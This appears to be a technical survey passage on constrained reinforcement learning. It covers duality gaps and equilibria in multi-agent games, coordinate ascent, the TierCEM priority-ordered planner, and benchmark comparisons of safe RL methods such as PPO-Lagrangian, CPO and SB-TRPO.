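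In the earlier example of a robot in a dead-end aisle, no equilibrium exists, even though the robots could easily keep their distance. Robot 1 is in the aisle and must stay at least 1 m from robot 2. Robot 2 has no constraint and gets a higher reward by driving in, so it will not stay out. Once it enters, robot 1 cannot satisfy its constraint. If the constraint applied to both robots, robot 2 would not be allowed to drive in, and this obstacle to an equilibrium would disappear.

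The condition isn't necessary, however. In the charging example, one robot can leave the other with no room to spare, yet there are infinitely many equilibria.

*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025) considers anytime constraints in which each player has its own budget. A player may deviate only if doing so keeps every player within budget. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists exactly when a feasible joint policy exists, provided the players can coordinate their random choices, for instance by following signals from a common dispatcher.

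McMahan states that the result also holds when the players randomise independently, as long as some such policy is feasible. A small game suggests that this claim needs another condition. Suppose three loading bays form a ring, and robot 2 must be either in robot 1's bay or in the next bay clockwise. Robot 1 earns a reward when they are in the same bay, and robot 2 earns one when they are in different bays. If both are in bay 1, robot 2 prefers bay 2. Robot 1 then prefers bay 2 as well, robot 2 prefers bay 3, and they keep moving around the ring indefinitely.

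The constraint prevents the robots from settling on choosing bays at random, as they could in an ordinary game of this sort. If robot 1 randomises between bays 1 and 2, only bay 2 is always permitted for robot 2, and robot 1 would then do better by always choosing bay 2. So there is no equilibrium in independent policies, even though both robots could safely stay in bay 1. There is an equilibrium if a dispatcher draws one of the six permitted pairs at random. Neither robot is then permitted to deviate, because choosing its own bay would sometimes break the constraint.

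### Why a multiplier can fail with several agents

For a single agent, the duality gap is zero under the conditions given earlier. Alatur and colleagues prove that this can fail with two agents, even when both have the same reward. In their counterexample, recast here as a choice of routes, each robot takes either a detour or a shortcut, and both receive the return in the table:

| | Robot 2 takes the detour | Robot 2 takes the shortcut |
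|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 takes the detour | 3 | 2 |
| Robot 1 takes the shortcut | 2 | 4 |

If both robots take the shortcut, they block it for everyone else, which incurs a cost of 1. The average cost must be at most 1/2. Let p and q be the probabilities that robots 1 and 2 take the shortcut. When they choose independently, the expected return is 3 − p − q + 3pq and the expected cost is pq. The best feasible choice is p = q = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, with a return of 4.5 − √2 ≈ 3.09.

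The Lagrangian is

$$L(p,q,\lambda)=3-p-q+3pq-\lambda\big(pq-\tfrac12\big).$$

For fixed q and λ, L is linear in p, so robot 1 can always maximize it by choosing one route with certainty. The same holds for robot 2. If both take the detour, L is 3 + λ/2, and if both take the shortcut, it is 4 − λ/2. The larger value is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 3.5. The dual value is therefore 3.5, and the gap is about 0.41.

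At λ = 1, the policies that maximise the Lagrangian are "both take the detour", which earns only 3, and "both take the shortcut", which uses twice the budget. The best feasible policy does not maximise the Lagrangian for any value of λ.

The robots could earn the full 3.5 if they shared a coin toss, with both taking the shortcut on heads and the detour on tails. A single controller for both robots could do this. The proof for one agent relies on such mixtures, but independent robots can't produce them. Either robot can bring the cost to zero by taking the detour, so the example already satisfies the existence condition, and more slack in the constraint would not fix the problem.

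Even when there is no duality gap, maximizing the Lagrangian may not lead to a feasible policy. If the return for taking different routes rises from 2 to 3, the expected return becomes 3 + pq, and the gap disappears. But at the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, the Lagrangian equals 3.5 for every policy, feasible or not, so maximizing it doesn't favor feasible policies or equilibria over any others.

Gradient methods have a related problem. At λ = 3 − √2 ≈ 1.59, the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero at the best feasible policy, but the policy is a saddle point because the Lagrangian rises if both robots move towards the shortcut together. Ordinary gradient updates of p, q and λ therefore drift away from it, however slowly or quickly λ adjusts. In this example, the quadratic term of the augmented Lagrangian makes the point locally stable if the term's weight ρ is greater than √2.

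Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that Lagrangian methods have produced good experimental results in cooperative games, though without guarantees. The counterexample doesn't show that these methods usually fail.

### Taking turns

Their remedy applies to *potential games*. In these games, when one player changes its policy, its return changes by exactly as much as a single function Φ of all the policies, called the potential. If all players share the same return, Φ is that return. Some games with separate objectives, such as certain models of traffic congestion, also have a potential. Any feasible policy that maximises Φ is a Nash policy, but finding one becomes intractable as the number of players grows.

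Alatur and colleagues therefore use *coordinate ascent*, in which one player moves at a time:

1. Start from a feasible set of policies.
2. Let each player compute a nearly optimal permitted response while the others keep their policies fixed. This is an ordinary CMDP, so single-agent methods apply.
3. Find the player that would gain the most. If it would gain more than ε/2, switch that player to its new policy and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

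When the algorithm stops, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. With n players, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, Φ can rise by at most nH in total. Every switch raises Φ by more than ε/2, so the algorithm stops after at most 2nH/ε rounds. For two players, six steps and ε = 0.1, the limit is 240 rounds.

In the route example, the algorithm's result depends on the starting point. If both robots always take the detour, neither gains by switching alone, so the algorithm stops immediately with a return of 3. If both start by taking the shortcut half the time, their return is 2.75. The first robot to move then switches to always taking the shortcut, which uses up the budget and raises the return to 3. Neither run finds the best feasible policy. Every pair with pq = 1/2 is an equilibrium, as every full split was at the charging station.

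Every intermediate policy has to be feasible, because if a solver returns a policy that exceeds the budget even slightly, the algorithm may get stuck at an infeasible policy. Finding the first feasible policy can be hard. With a single constraint, one can look for it by minimising the cost as if one controller ran all the robots. This problem always has a deterministic solution, which the robots can carry out separately.

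Alatur and colleagues bound the number of samples the players need if they have to learn the dynamics. With a simulator that they can start from any state, the bound grows as H⁸/(ε³ζ²), where ζ is the smallest slack that any player can secure in its constraint when the others act as unhelpfully as possible. If the players can only run policies and must also satisfy the average constraint while learning, the bound grows as H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²), where c is at most ζ. Halving ε multiplies this second bound by 32, compared with 8 for the first. At the charging station ζ is zero, so neither bound applies.

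The experiments covered only the version with known dynamics. In one, two robots crossed a 4 × 4 grid and had to keep the expected number of collisions below 0.1. Coordinate ascent produced a policy that collides once with probability 0.1, while one solution of the dual problem collides every time. The other was a congestion game with eight players and two time steps, in which the average cost started at zero and ended close to the budget of 0.5.

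### When even a feasible policy is hard to find

Coordinate ascent needs a feasible policy to start from. McMahan proves that under anytime constraints, even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is NP-hard even for two-player zero-sum games with a single state, two joint actions and fixed whole-number costs.

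The proof uses a reduction by McMahan and Zhu from the *partition problem*, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. At step h, player 1 chooses whether to add the h-th number to its own running cost or to player 2's. Each player's budget is half the sum of the list. Since every number is added to one cost or the other, both players can stay within budget only if each total is exactly half the sum. Player 2 makes no decisions. The argument doesn't use the rewards, so the game can be zero-sum.

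For the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, each budget is 5, and player 1 can succeed by putting 3 and 2 in one group. For 3, 3, 2, each budget is 4, and player 1 cannot succeed. If the budgets limited only average cost, the problem would be trivial, because player 1 could toss a fair coin for each number and each group's expected total would be exactly half the sum. For 3, 3, 2, that policy meets both average constraints but breaks an anytime constraint in every episode.

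Polynomial time becomes possible again if the players may exceed their budgets by a small amount ε. McMahan's approximation has three steps:

1. Round every cost down to a multiple of ε/H. Over H steps, the rounding hides at most ε of cost.
2. Add the rounded running totals to the state. Then delete every joint action that could lead to a dead end, meaning a position from which the players cannot finish the episode within budget.
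3. Work backwards from the last step. At each remaining state, use linear programming to find an equilibrium among the remaining joint actions.

The second step resembles the elimination procedure for invariant sets in the first section. It keeps an action only if all its random outcomes can still lead to the end of the episode, and it keeps a state if at least one of that state's actions remains.

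The approximation runs in polynomial time if the largest single-step cost is not too large relative to the budget, but the number of combinations of running totals grows exponentially with the number of players. With a budget of 10, 100 steps and ε = 0.5, each player has about 2,000 possible totals, so two players have about 4 million combinations and three have about 8 billion. The players also need the common dispatcher to play the resulting equilibrium, because the linear program assigns probabilities to joint actions.

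### Teams with a limit at every step

Li and Azizan extend dual policy iteration, which the previous section described for one controller and an adversary, to teams whose members share a reward. Each agent has its own pair of policies, and the safety constraint is again state-wise.

The agents update their policies one at a time. With ten agents and five actions each, choosing the best joint action would mean comparing nearly 10 million combinations, while ten separate updates require only 50 comparisons. Each agent first adjusts its safety policy to raise the team's safety value, given the latest policies of the others. The agents then improve their task policies in turn, each using only actions that keep the team in states from which it knows how to stay safe, given what the others are doing.

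Li and Azizan prove that the safety policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, and they claim that the whole method converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium. Their analysis assumes cooperative agents and dynamics without randomness. The method may find a smaller set of safe states than the true one. Suppose two robots are carrying a shelf straight towards a pillar. If both turn left, they miss it, but if only one turns, the shelf still hits. Neither robot can improve the outcome alone, so the method may class the position as unsafe even though the robots could avoid the pillar by turning together.

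Their simplified safety value is also sensitive to approximation errors. It multiplies the margin at each future step by a discount factor that shrinks towards zero, and takes the smallest result. Any state from which the team stays safe forever therefore has a value of zero, however wide the margin. With a discount of 0.99, a violation of size 1 that is 500 steps away gives a value of only about −0.007, so a small error in a neural network could make the state look safe. Li and Azizan note that their method also works with other forms of the discount.

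The practical version, called MADAC, replaces the exact calculations with neural networks. In the reported experiments, it earned much higher rewards and had fewer violations than existing methods on benchmarks for safe multi-agent learning. The convergence proof doesn't cover this version.

### Keeping multipliers local

Larger teams may not be able to share everything they know. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent its own constraint and multiplier. The agents try to maximise their average return. Each agent's policy depends on the states and policy parameters of nearby agents, but the agent exchanges its true parameters and multiplier only with its immediate neighbours. It estimates the other agents' parameters and multipliers from what those neighbours pass on.

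Dai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm reaches a point where small changes to the policy parameters would barely improve the Lagrangian. One part of the remaining error comes from ignoring distant agents, and it shrinks as each agent collects rewards from further away. This guarantee is much weaker than convergence to an equilibrium. They state that their solution is not a Nash equilibrium and that the theorem doesn't imply feasibility, and they use simulations to check the constraints.

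Their simulation has 25 transmitters on a 5 × 5 grid. A transmitter earns a reward when its packet reaches an access point that no other transmitter is using, and its constraint limits how often it may transmit. They report better performance than existing algorithms. However, this small network only partly tests how well the method works when agents cannot see most of the team. Transmitters in diagonally adjacent squares share an access point, so no two are more than four links apart.

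| Method | What it converges to | Main assumptions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate ascent (Alatur and colleagues) | A nearly exact Nash policy, not necessarily the best | A potential game with average constraints, a feasible start, players who take turns | Simulations with 2 and 8 players |
| Rounded costs (McMahan) | A correlated equilibrium that exceeds each budget by at most ε | Known game, bounded costs, few players, a shared random signal | None; theory only |
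| Multi-agent dual policy iteration (Li and Azizan) | A generalised Nash equilibrium | Shared reward, no randomness in the dynamics, exact calculation | Benchmarks, using a neural-network version |
| Distributed primal–dual learning (Dai and colleagues) | An approximately stationary policy, possibly infeasible | Shared goal, bounded multipliers, communication between neighbours | One simulated network with 25 agents |

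### Dividing the budget in advance

A simpler approach is to give each player its own part of the limit before learning starts. If each robot at the charging station may draw at most 0.5 kW, the robots can learn at the same time without coordinating, and no combination of their choices can overload the station. But if robot 1 needs only 0.2 kW, 0.3 kW of its share goes unused. The outcome is then not an equilibrium of the original game, because robot 2 could gain by taking the spare power.

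A shared constraint is easiest to divide when the total cost is a sum of the players' separate contributions. When the players also have separate dynamics, Alatur and colleagues find a feasible starting policy by having each player minimise its own contribution. Some other constraints can be divided too. In the route example, letting each robot take the shortcut at most 1/√2 (about 71%) of the time guarantees pq ≤ 1/2 and still permits the best feasible policy. The hard part is choosing the limits, since limits of 100% and 50% also guarantee pq ≤ 1/2 but allow a return of at most 3.

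### Solving for an equilibrium directly

If the players' objectives and dynamics are known, a solver can treat the equilibrium conditions as a system of equations. At the charging station, with the logarithmic rewards, they are

$$\frac{2}{x_1}=\lambda_1,\qquad \frac{1}{x_2}=\lambda_2,\qquad x_1+x_2=1.$$

These three equations have four unknowns, so their solutions form a line. *Newton's method*, which repeatedly solves a straight-line approximation to the equations, needs as many independent equations as unknowns. Setting λ₁ = λ₂ adds the missing equation, so a common multiplier both selects an equilibrium and makes it easier to compute.

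An *interior-point* solver approaches the power limit from below. It requires each multiplier times the unused power to equal a small number μ, then shrinks μ towards zero. In this example the common multiplier is 3 + μ. The robots draw 0.5 and 0.25 kW when μ = 1, and about 0.65 and 0.32 kW when μ = 0.1. These values approach 2/3 and 1/3 kW as μ shrinks.

The solver's settings can therefore determine which equilibrium it finds. If both robots use the same μ, their multipliers are equal and the solver approaches the variational equilibrium. If robot 1's μ is always twice robot 2's, λ₁ is twice λ₂ and each robot gets half the power. The choice of μ affects how the robots share power, even though an engineer might regard it as a purely numerical setting.

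In a dynamical game, these equations usually describe one fixed sequence of actions for each player. A planner can solve them repeatedly over a short horizon, as in MPC. This lets the players react to new states, but it only approximates an equilibrium in feedback policies, because each plan doesn't account for how the others would respond if the state turned out differently. When the objectives or dynamics are not well behaved, a solution may also fail to be an equilibrium, because the equations test only whether a player could gain by making a small change.

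A designer can look for several equilibria by starting the search from many randomly drawn points, often called particles. In the route example, coordinate ascent takes both robots to the detour if each begins by taking the shortcut less than a third of the time. If both begin above a third, the search ends at one of the pairs with pq = 1/2, where the return lies between 3 and 3.09. A sample of starting points would reveal both kinds of equilibrium, and the designer could choose the best one found. Both robots would still have to use the chosen equilibrium.

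## How much task performance do constraints cost?

In the two-route example, the robot can earn 10 with no limit and 7 with an average cost limit of 5. A robot that always takes the detour stays within the limit but earns only 6. Of the 4 units it loses, 3 are due to the limit and 1 is due to taking the detour more often than the limit requires. Experiments usually show only the total loss, so a low return can make a constraint seem to reduce performance more than it does.

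### The trade-off curve

Let J*(d) be the highest expected return that any policy can earn with an expected cost of at most d:

$$J^*(d)=\max_{\pi}\,\{\,J(\pi)\;:\;J_C(\pi)\le d\,\}.$$

The graph of J* against d is the *trade-off curve*. In the two-route example, it follows the line 6 + d/5 up to d = 20 and stays at 10 after that. The slope of the line, 0.2, is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. A trade-off curve never falls as the budget grows. If the robot may pick between policies at random, the curve is also concave, so each extra unit of budget raises J* by no more than the one before. If the robot can't randomise, the curve in the example stays at 6 until the budget reaches 20 and then jumps to 10.

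Constraints can make a task more expensive in three ways:

- The *price of conflict* is J*(∞) − J*(d), the return that even the best policy has to give up (3 in the example).
- The *price of caution* is J*(d) − J(π), the further return that a method loses because it finds a feasible policy π below the curve (1 for the robot that always takes the detour).
- The *price of search* is the extra samples and computing time needed to find a feasible policy.

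Nobody knows J* for a realistic robot, but experiments can give bounds. If one method finds a feasible policy with a return of 60, another feasible policy with a return of 25 has a price of caution of at least 35. The price of conflict is harder to measure, because a policy trained without constraints may also fall well short of the best possible return.

With several constraints, the curve becomes a surface with one axis for each budget. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that take a target return and the remaining budgets as inputs, so one network can cover many points on this surface. A policy given too high a target for its budgets can violate the constraints, and a target that suits one constraint may be too high for another. *CORMA* therefore trains a separate network for each constraint to predict an achievable return, then combines the predictions into one target.

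### Standing still to stay safe

Sometimes no policy can do the task within every limit. Feasibility-first selection then favours whatever keeps the limits, and for many robots the easiest way to do that is to stop. TierCEM, a planner that Roldan Sanchez and colleagues published in October 2026, lets the designer say which limit should give way instead. Each constraint n has a margin m_n, which is positive when a plan satisfies the constraint. TierCEM samples plans and refits its distribution as ordinary CEM does, but it chooses the elites differently:

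1. Go through the constraints from the highest priority to the lowest, and discard the remaining samples that violate each one.
2. If a constraint would eliminate every remaining sample, keep those samples and rank them by their margin on that constraint. Ignore all constraints below it.
3. If some samples satisfy every constraint, rank them by their margin on the lowest-priority one.

Progress towards the goal can be one of the constraints. Suppose the warehouse robot has drawn five plans, with these margins in metres:

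| Plan | Progress | Distance outside walkway | Distance inside lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (stand still) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| D | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| E | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

If the constraints are ordered progress, walkway, lane, the planner discards A first, then D and E. Both B and C leave the lane, so the planner keeps both and ranks C higher because it leaves by less. If the lane comes before the walkway, only D and E satisfy the first two constraints, and E ranks higher. If progress comes last, only A satisfies the other two, and the robot stands still. The constrained cross-entropy method would also favour A because it is the only plan that breaks neither spatial limit.

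Roldan Sanchez and colleagues first tested TierCEM on a simulated robot in a lane that a round forbidden region blocks completely. The robot sets its velocity directly, so it can stop at any moment. They compared TierCEM with the constrained cross-entropy method and with two versions of ordinary CEM that subtract penalties, one with equal weights for the two limits and one with weights tuned to the order. Each cell gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which the robot reached the goal, broke the higher-priority limit and broke the lower-priority limit:

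| Method | Region ranks above lane | Lane ranks above region |
|---|---|---|
| TierCEM, task first | 20 / 0 / 20 | 20 / 0 / 20 |
| Constrained cross-entropy method | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Equal penalties | 20 / 20 / 12 | 20 / 11 / 20 |
| Tuned penalties | 20 / 0 / 20 | 20 / 0 / 20 |

The constrained cross-entropy method satisfied both constraints but never reached the goal, as its ranking rule implies. The planner with equal penalties cannot account for the order of the constraints, so under either order it crossed the forbidden region in all 20 runs and left the lane in 11 or 12. When the shared weight was raised from 0.05 to 2, the robot still entered the region in every run. At a weight of 5, it mostly stalled and reached the goal only twice.

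Tuned penalties did as well as TierCEM, but only with a suitable ratio between the weights. With the lane ranked higher, a ratio of 25 to 1 prevented every lane violation, while 5 to 1 allowed violations in 6 of 20 runs and 2.5 to 1 allowed them in 15 of 20. TierCEM needs no such ratio, but it still needs tuning. Lowering the initial variance of its samples from 1.00 to 0.75 cut its successes from 5 out of 5 to 2 with the region ranked higher, and to none with the lane ranked higher.

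Ranking the task first doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes it. When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues narrowed the lane, TierCEM with the region ranked above the lane reached the goal in only 2 of 10 runs, while a planner without constraints always reached it. One possible reason is that the first filter accepts any positive progress, so a plan that barely moves forward passes as easily as one that moves quickly.

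A robot with momentum can't always stop in time to satisfy its constraints. In a test without a progress constraint, a robot that started 1.6 units from the forbidden region and needed 0.82 units to stop stayed out of the region but left the lane. When it started faster and needed 1.67 units to stop, it entered the region, even though avoiding it was the top priority. No order of constraints can keep the robot within a limit once it has left the invariant set, the states from which it can continue to respect that limit.

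### Pushing a block

The second test, Push-T, is a standard simulated task in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The tool again faces a lane and an obstacle, but here a narrow set of paths satisfies both limits and still completes the task. The table compares the constrained cross-entropy method with TierCEM in the order task, obstacle, lane. Each cell gives the block's final distance from the target in pixels, then the percentage of steps in which the tool broke the obstacle and lane limits. All figures are averages over 20 runs.

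| Setting | Constrained cross-entropy method | TierCEM |
|---|---|---|
| Original target | 21 / 0.4% / 0.3% | 21 / 0.5% / 65% |
| Farther target | 56 / 1.5% / 1.6% | 16 / 3.8% / 72% |
| Farthest target | 88 / 3.5% / 3.3% | 31 / 3.1% / 57% |
| Learned model | 105 / 0.4% / 1.6% | 58 / 10.4% / 66% |

At the original target, the constrained cross-entropy method was clearly better than TierCEM. It placed the block just as accurately and almost never left the lane, while TierCEM left it in two-thirds of steps. TierCEM gives up a constraint whenever the current batch contains no plan that satisfies everything, so it can do this when such a plan exists but is hard to find, as well as when none exists.

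As the target moved farther away, the constrained cross-entropy method fell increasingly short of it, while TierCEM kept moving toward it. At the farthest target, the two methods broke the obstacle limit about equally often, so TierCEM gained its accuracy by violating the lane constraint.

In the last row, a neural network predicts the result of each plan from images, and other networks estimate progress and the probability of a violation. TierCEM broke the obstacle limit in 10.4% of steps, although that limit ranked above the lane constraint. Errors in the networks are one likely cause. Another is the priority order, since the planner may enter the obstacle when it finds no other way to make progress. This test also used 300 samples per iteration instead of 1,200, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the learned model.

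Roldan Sanchez and colleagues studied model errors separately, in a simpler navigation task with five runs per condition. With noisy estimates of the margins, the robot stopped well short of the goal, because one bad estimate is enough to reject a plan. With exact margins but a large error in the predicted speed, it reached the goal and broke a constraint in three of the five runs. An error in a learned model can increase the performance lost to caution or cause violations, depending on which part of the model is wrong.

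They also ran a Push-T variant in which the constraints, an obstacle and the boundary of the workspace, did not conflict with the task. TierCEM ignored the constraints in its early iterations and filtered samples in the rest, and the number of filtered iterations varied from none to all 30. With no filtering, the tool was outside the boundary in 41% of steps and the block ended 15 pixels from its target. With filtering in the last 25 iterations, the results were 27% and 19 pixels, and with filtering in all 30, they were 21% and 27 pixels. Extending the filtering from 25 iterations to 30 thus added twice as much error as the first 25 had, for less than half the reduction in time outside the boundary. Some paths satisfy both constraints and complete the task, so the lost accuracy comes from the method's caution rather than from a conflict between the constraints and the task. The constrained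 cross-entropy method did about as well as full filtering (20% and 26 pixels).

### May the task outrank a safety limit?

Whether the task should take priority over a constraint depends on what the constraint protects. Few people would object if a warehouse robot crossed a painted lane marking to get around a fallen box. But if the constraint keeps the robot away from pedestrians, a robot that puts the task first will enter the walkway whenever it finds no other way forward. Stopping and calling for help is then the right outcome, and it would be a mistake to count it as a failure to reach the goal.

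But stopping isn't always safe. A car that halts on a motorway creates a new hazard, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. For such systems, the designer has to include a safe place to stop in the safety requirement.

The experiments with conflicting limits put the task either first or last, but it can also go in the middle. With the order walkway, progress, lane, the planner in the example would discard D and E, then A, and choose C, just as it does with progress first. The two orders give different results only when every plan that makes progress enters the walkway, in which case the robot stays out unless progress comes first. In this example, protecting the walkway doesn't reduce task performance as long as the planner can find a detour.

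Somebody has to choose the priority order that TierCEM uses. The company that runs the warehouse gains from faster deliveries while pedestrians bear the risk, so it would be hard to defend letting the company choose alone. An order is at least easier to inspect than a set of weights. A safety officer can object to "deliveries before pedestrians" but may not notice what is wrong with weights of 0.5 and 0.02. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues point to an earlier system, Rulebooks, that ranks traffic rules so that better lane keeping can never make up for a collision. Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list the safety of people, the environment and the robot as separate concerns, and regard the balance between them as an open problem.

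Strict priorities have their own drawback, because they rule out even a slight breach of a higher-priority limit to prevent a severe breach of a lower one. A robot that ranks staying off a walkway above avoiding shelves would knock over a whole row of shelves to keep one wheel from going a centimetre over the walkway, even when the walkway is empty.

### Benchmarks with a budget of zero

Most comparisons between methods use shared sets of simulated tasks. OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and Safety-Gymnasium extended it in 2023. Their tasks include reaching goals, moving in a circle and pushing an object. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode.

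Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object that a budget of 25 makes no sense if every unit of cost stands for a collision. They tested eleven methods with a budget of zero on harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training each one for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The table shows five of the methods on two tasks. Each cell gives the return, the average cost and the share of episodes without any violation:

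| Method | Point robot, reaching goals | Car, circling |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 / 18 / 68% | 7.5 / 0.3 / 99% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 / 42 / 47% | 8.7 / 22 / 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 / 17 / 79% | 13 / 18 / 81% |
| CPO | −1.5 / 9.3 / 86% | 1.0 / 1.0 / 99% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 / 88 / 34% | 8.4 / 3.9 / 96% |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used algorithm without constraints, and the two Lagrangian methods add a learned multiplier to PPO and TRPO. FOCOPS is a simpler method related to CPO. None of the five reached zero cost on the goal task, so their returns there reflect different trade-offs between return and cost, and FOCOPS's high return doesn't make it the best method. The comparison is clearer on the circling task, where SB-TRPO's return was 6.5 higher than CPO's at a lower cost, so CPO's low return can't be due to the constraint.

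Wagner and colleagues explain this loss with a small example. Suppose the warehouse robot earns its reward by entering an aisle, where it can turn left, into a shelf, or right, which is safe. The best policy always enters and always turns right. If the first policy sometimes turns left, it is over budget, and CPO takes recovery steps. Turning left less often reduces cost, but so does entering the aisle less often, and no update makes the robot enter more often. If it enters 30% of the time at the start, its final return is at most 30% of the best policy's return.

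SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share, here 75%, of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. The update can use the rest of the permitted change to increase reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and exact updates, this rule converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best return at that cost. Raising the share made the trained policies safer but lowered their return. On the hardest tasks, every method still violated the constraints.

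When Wagner and colleagues relaxed the constraint on the other methods by raising the cost budget from 0 to 15, costs rose on the easier tasks but return increased little. On the harder tasks, return rose modestly and safety clearly declined.

### Benchmarks with a budget of 25

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, used a much faster simulator to compare seven constrained methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. Every method trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds and a budget of 25. The table gives the return and average cost of the final policies on three tasks at the easiest level:

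| Method | Pushing a block | Humanoid, height limit | Humanoid, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 64.5 / 228 | 5,230 / 20 | 5,376 / 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 26.6 / 18 | 2,793 / 6 | 2,443 / 12 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 17.2 / 20 | 3,717 / 8 | 2,416 / 14 |
| FOCOPS | 64.3 / 24 | 2,564 / 6 | 228 / 3 |
| P3O | 47.7 / 27 | 2,329 / 7 | 1,626 / 19 |
| CRPO | 17.3 / 25 | 1,847 / 5 | 2,824 / 29 |

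P3O raises a penalty while the policy is over its cost budget. CRPO improves the return when the policy is within budget and reduces the cost otherwise. Feasibility-first selection applies a similar rule to sampled candidates.

The height limit is the clearest example of return lost to caution. PPO ignored the constraint and still ended within budget, so a return of at least 5,230 is possible at a cost below 25. PPO-Lagrangian's return was 47% lower, and none of that loss comes from a conflict between the task and the height limit. A Lagrangian version of SAC (soft actor–critic) reached 4,988 on the same task within the budget.

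In the pushing task, FOCOPS stayed within the cost budget and earned almost the same return as PPO, whose cost was nine times the budget. At least 37.7 units of the return that PPO-Lagrangian lost are therefore due to the method rather than the constraint. With the speed limit, reward and constraint probably conflict to some extent, because faster running earns more reward. FOCOPS did very badly there, and no method was best across all the tasks.

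A constrained method can get a higher return than an unconstrained one. On the second level of a navigation task, PPO had a return of 30 and a cost of 97, while FOCOPS had a return of 73 and a cost of 25. A constraint can't increase the best possible return, so PPO's return must have been far below it. The difference between the two returns therefore doesn't measure how much return is lost by adding the constraint.

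Gradient methods can also stall. The hardest walking task allows a six-legged robot to put only its two centre feet on the ground. Five constrained methods met the limit, with costs between 1.1 and 1.6, but their returns were between 0 and 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO. Nobody has shown whether the robot could walk on those two feet, so the returns might be low because the constraint conflicts with walking or because the methods restrict the robot more than the constraint requires.

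Tomilin and colleagues also traced part of a trade-off curve by training PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it to 35 increased it, as one would expect from a concave curve.

In their summary, a policy is safe only if its average cost is below 25. By that measure, PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of the combinations of task and level, FOCOPS in 83% and the PID version in 79%. However, the PID version failed four of the eight second-level tasks with costs between 25.2 and 26.5, which the measure treats the same as another method's cost of 267 in the speed-limit task. A budget of 25 is also stricter in tasks with longer episodes. If every violating step costs 1, it allows violations in 12.5% of a 200-step episode but only 1.25% of a 2,000-step one.

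### Do learned models help?

Neither comparison includes methods that learn a model of the environment. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compares its own world-model method with SafeDreamer and several model-free methods, which had at most 5 million training steps. SafeDreamer stopped improving on navigation tasks with complex legged robots, while model-free methods continued to learn. Learning a model therefore doesn't always reduce the performance lost to safety constraints, even though the planners described earlier often needed far less data.

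The same comparison tested PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 2 and 25. The version with a budget of 2 had the worst return and the worst safety. On the true trade-off curve, a smaller budget can never lead to a higher cost, so this result reflects a failure of training. Gu and colleagues had warned that a budget of zero or less may produce poor reward.

*SafeOR-Gym (2025)*, a benchmark of planning problems from operations research, found that trust-region methods such as CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian gave steadier results than methods that reuse old data or adjust the Lagrange multiplier with a controller.

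### Violations during training

Two methods with the same final cost can accumulate very different total costs during training, so *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (2026)* also reports a *cost rate*, the total cost during training divided by the total number of steps. If a robot has a cost of 100 per 1,000-step episode during the first half of training and none afterwards, its final cost is 0 but its cost rate is 0.05.

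Tomilin and colleagues instead measure the average amount by which a policy exceeds its budget d during training, as a fraction of the budget:

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt,$$

where Ĉ(t) is the episode cost after t steps, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. With a budget of 25, a method whose cost is 75 for the first tenth of training and 20 afterwards scores 0.1 × 50/25 = 0.2. A method that stays at exactly 25 throughout scores zero, although its cost rate is positive.

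They report this measure for four methods at the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average but had the most violations on seven of the eight tasks. With the speed limit, its average excess over the budget during training was larger than the budget itself, but its final cost of 19 was within budget. The PID version had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either had any. In the pushing and circling tasks, all four methods clearly exceeded the budget during training. FOCOPS stayed within the speed-limit budget throughout but barely learned to move.

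### Settings, seeds and computing time

Some of the differences between methods come from settings that have nothing to do with safety. PPO has a clipping parameter that limits how much each update can change the probabilities of actions. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's return in the pushing task rose from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed at about 25. That is higher than the 64.3 FOCOPS earned in the main comparison, so the ranking of the two methods may depend on this one setting. (The tuning runs used 300 million steps and three seeds.)

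The uncertainty in final scores also depends on the number of seeds. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds it was still about 30% on the hardest tasks. Small differences between methods in a five-seed comparison are therefore weak evidence. In the goal task of Wagner and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 2.8 with a standard deviation of 2.2, so its lead over SB-TRPO's 2.4 is too small to show that it performs better.

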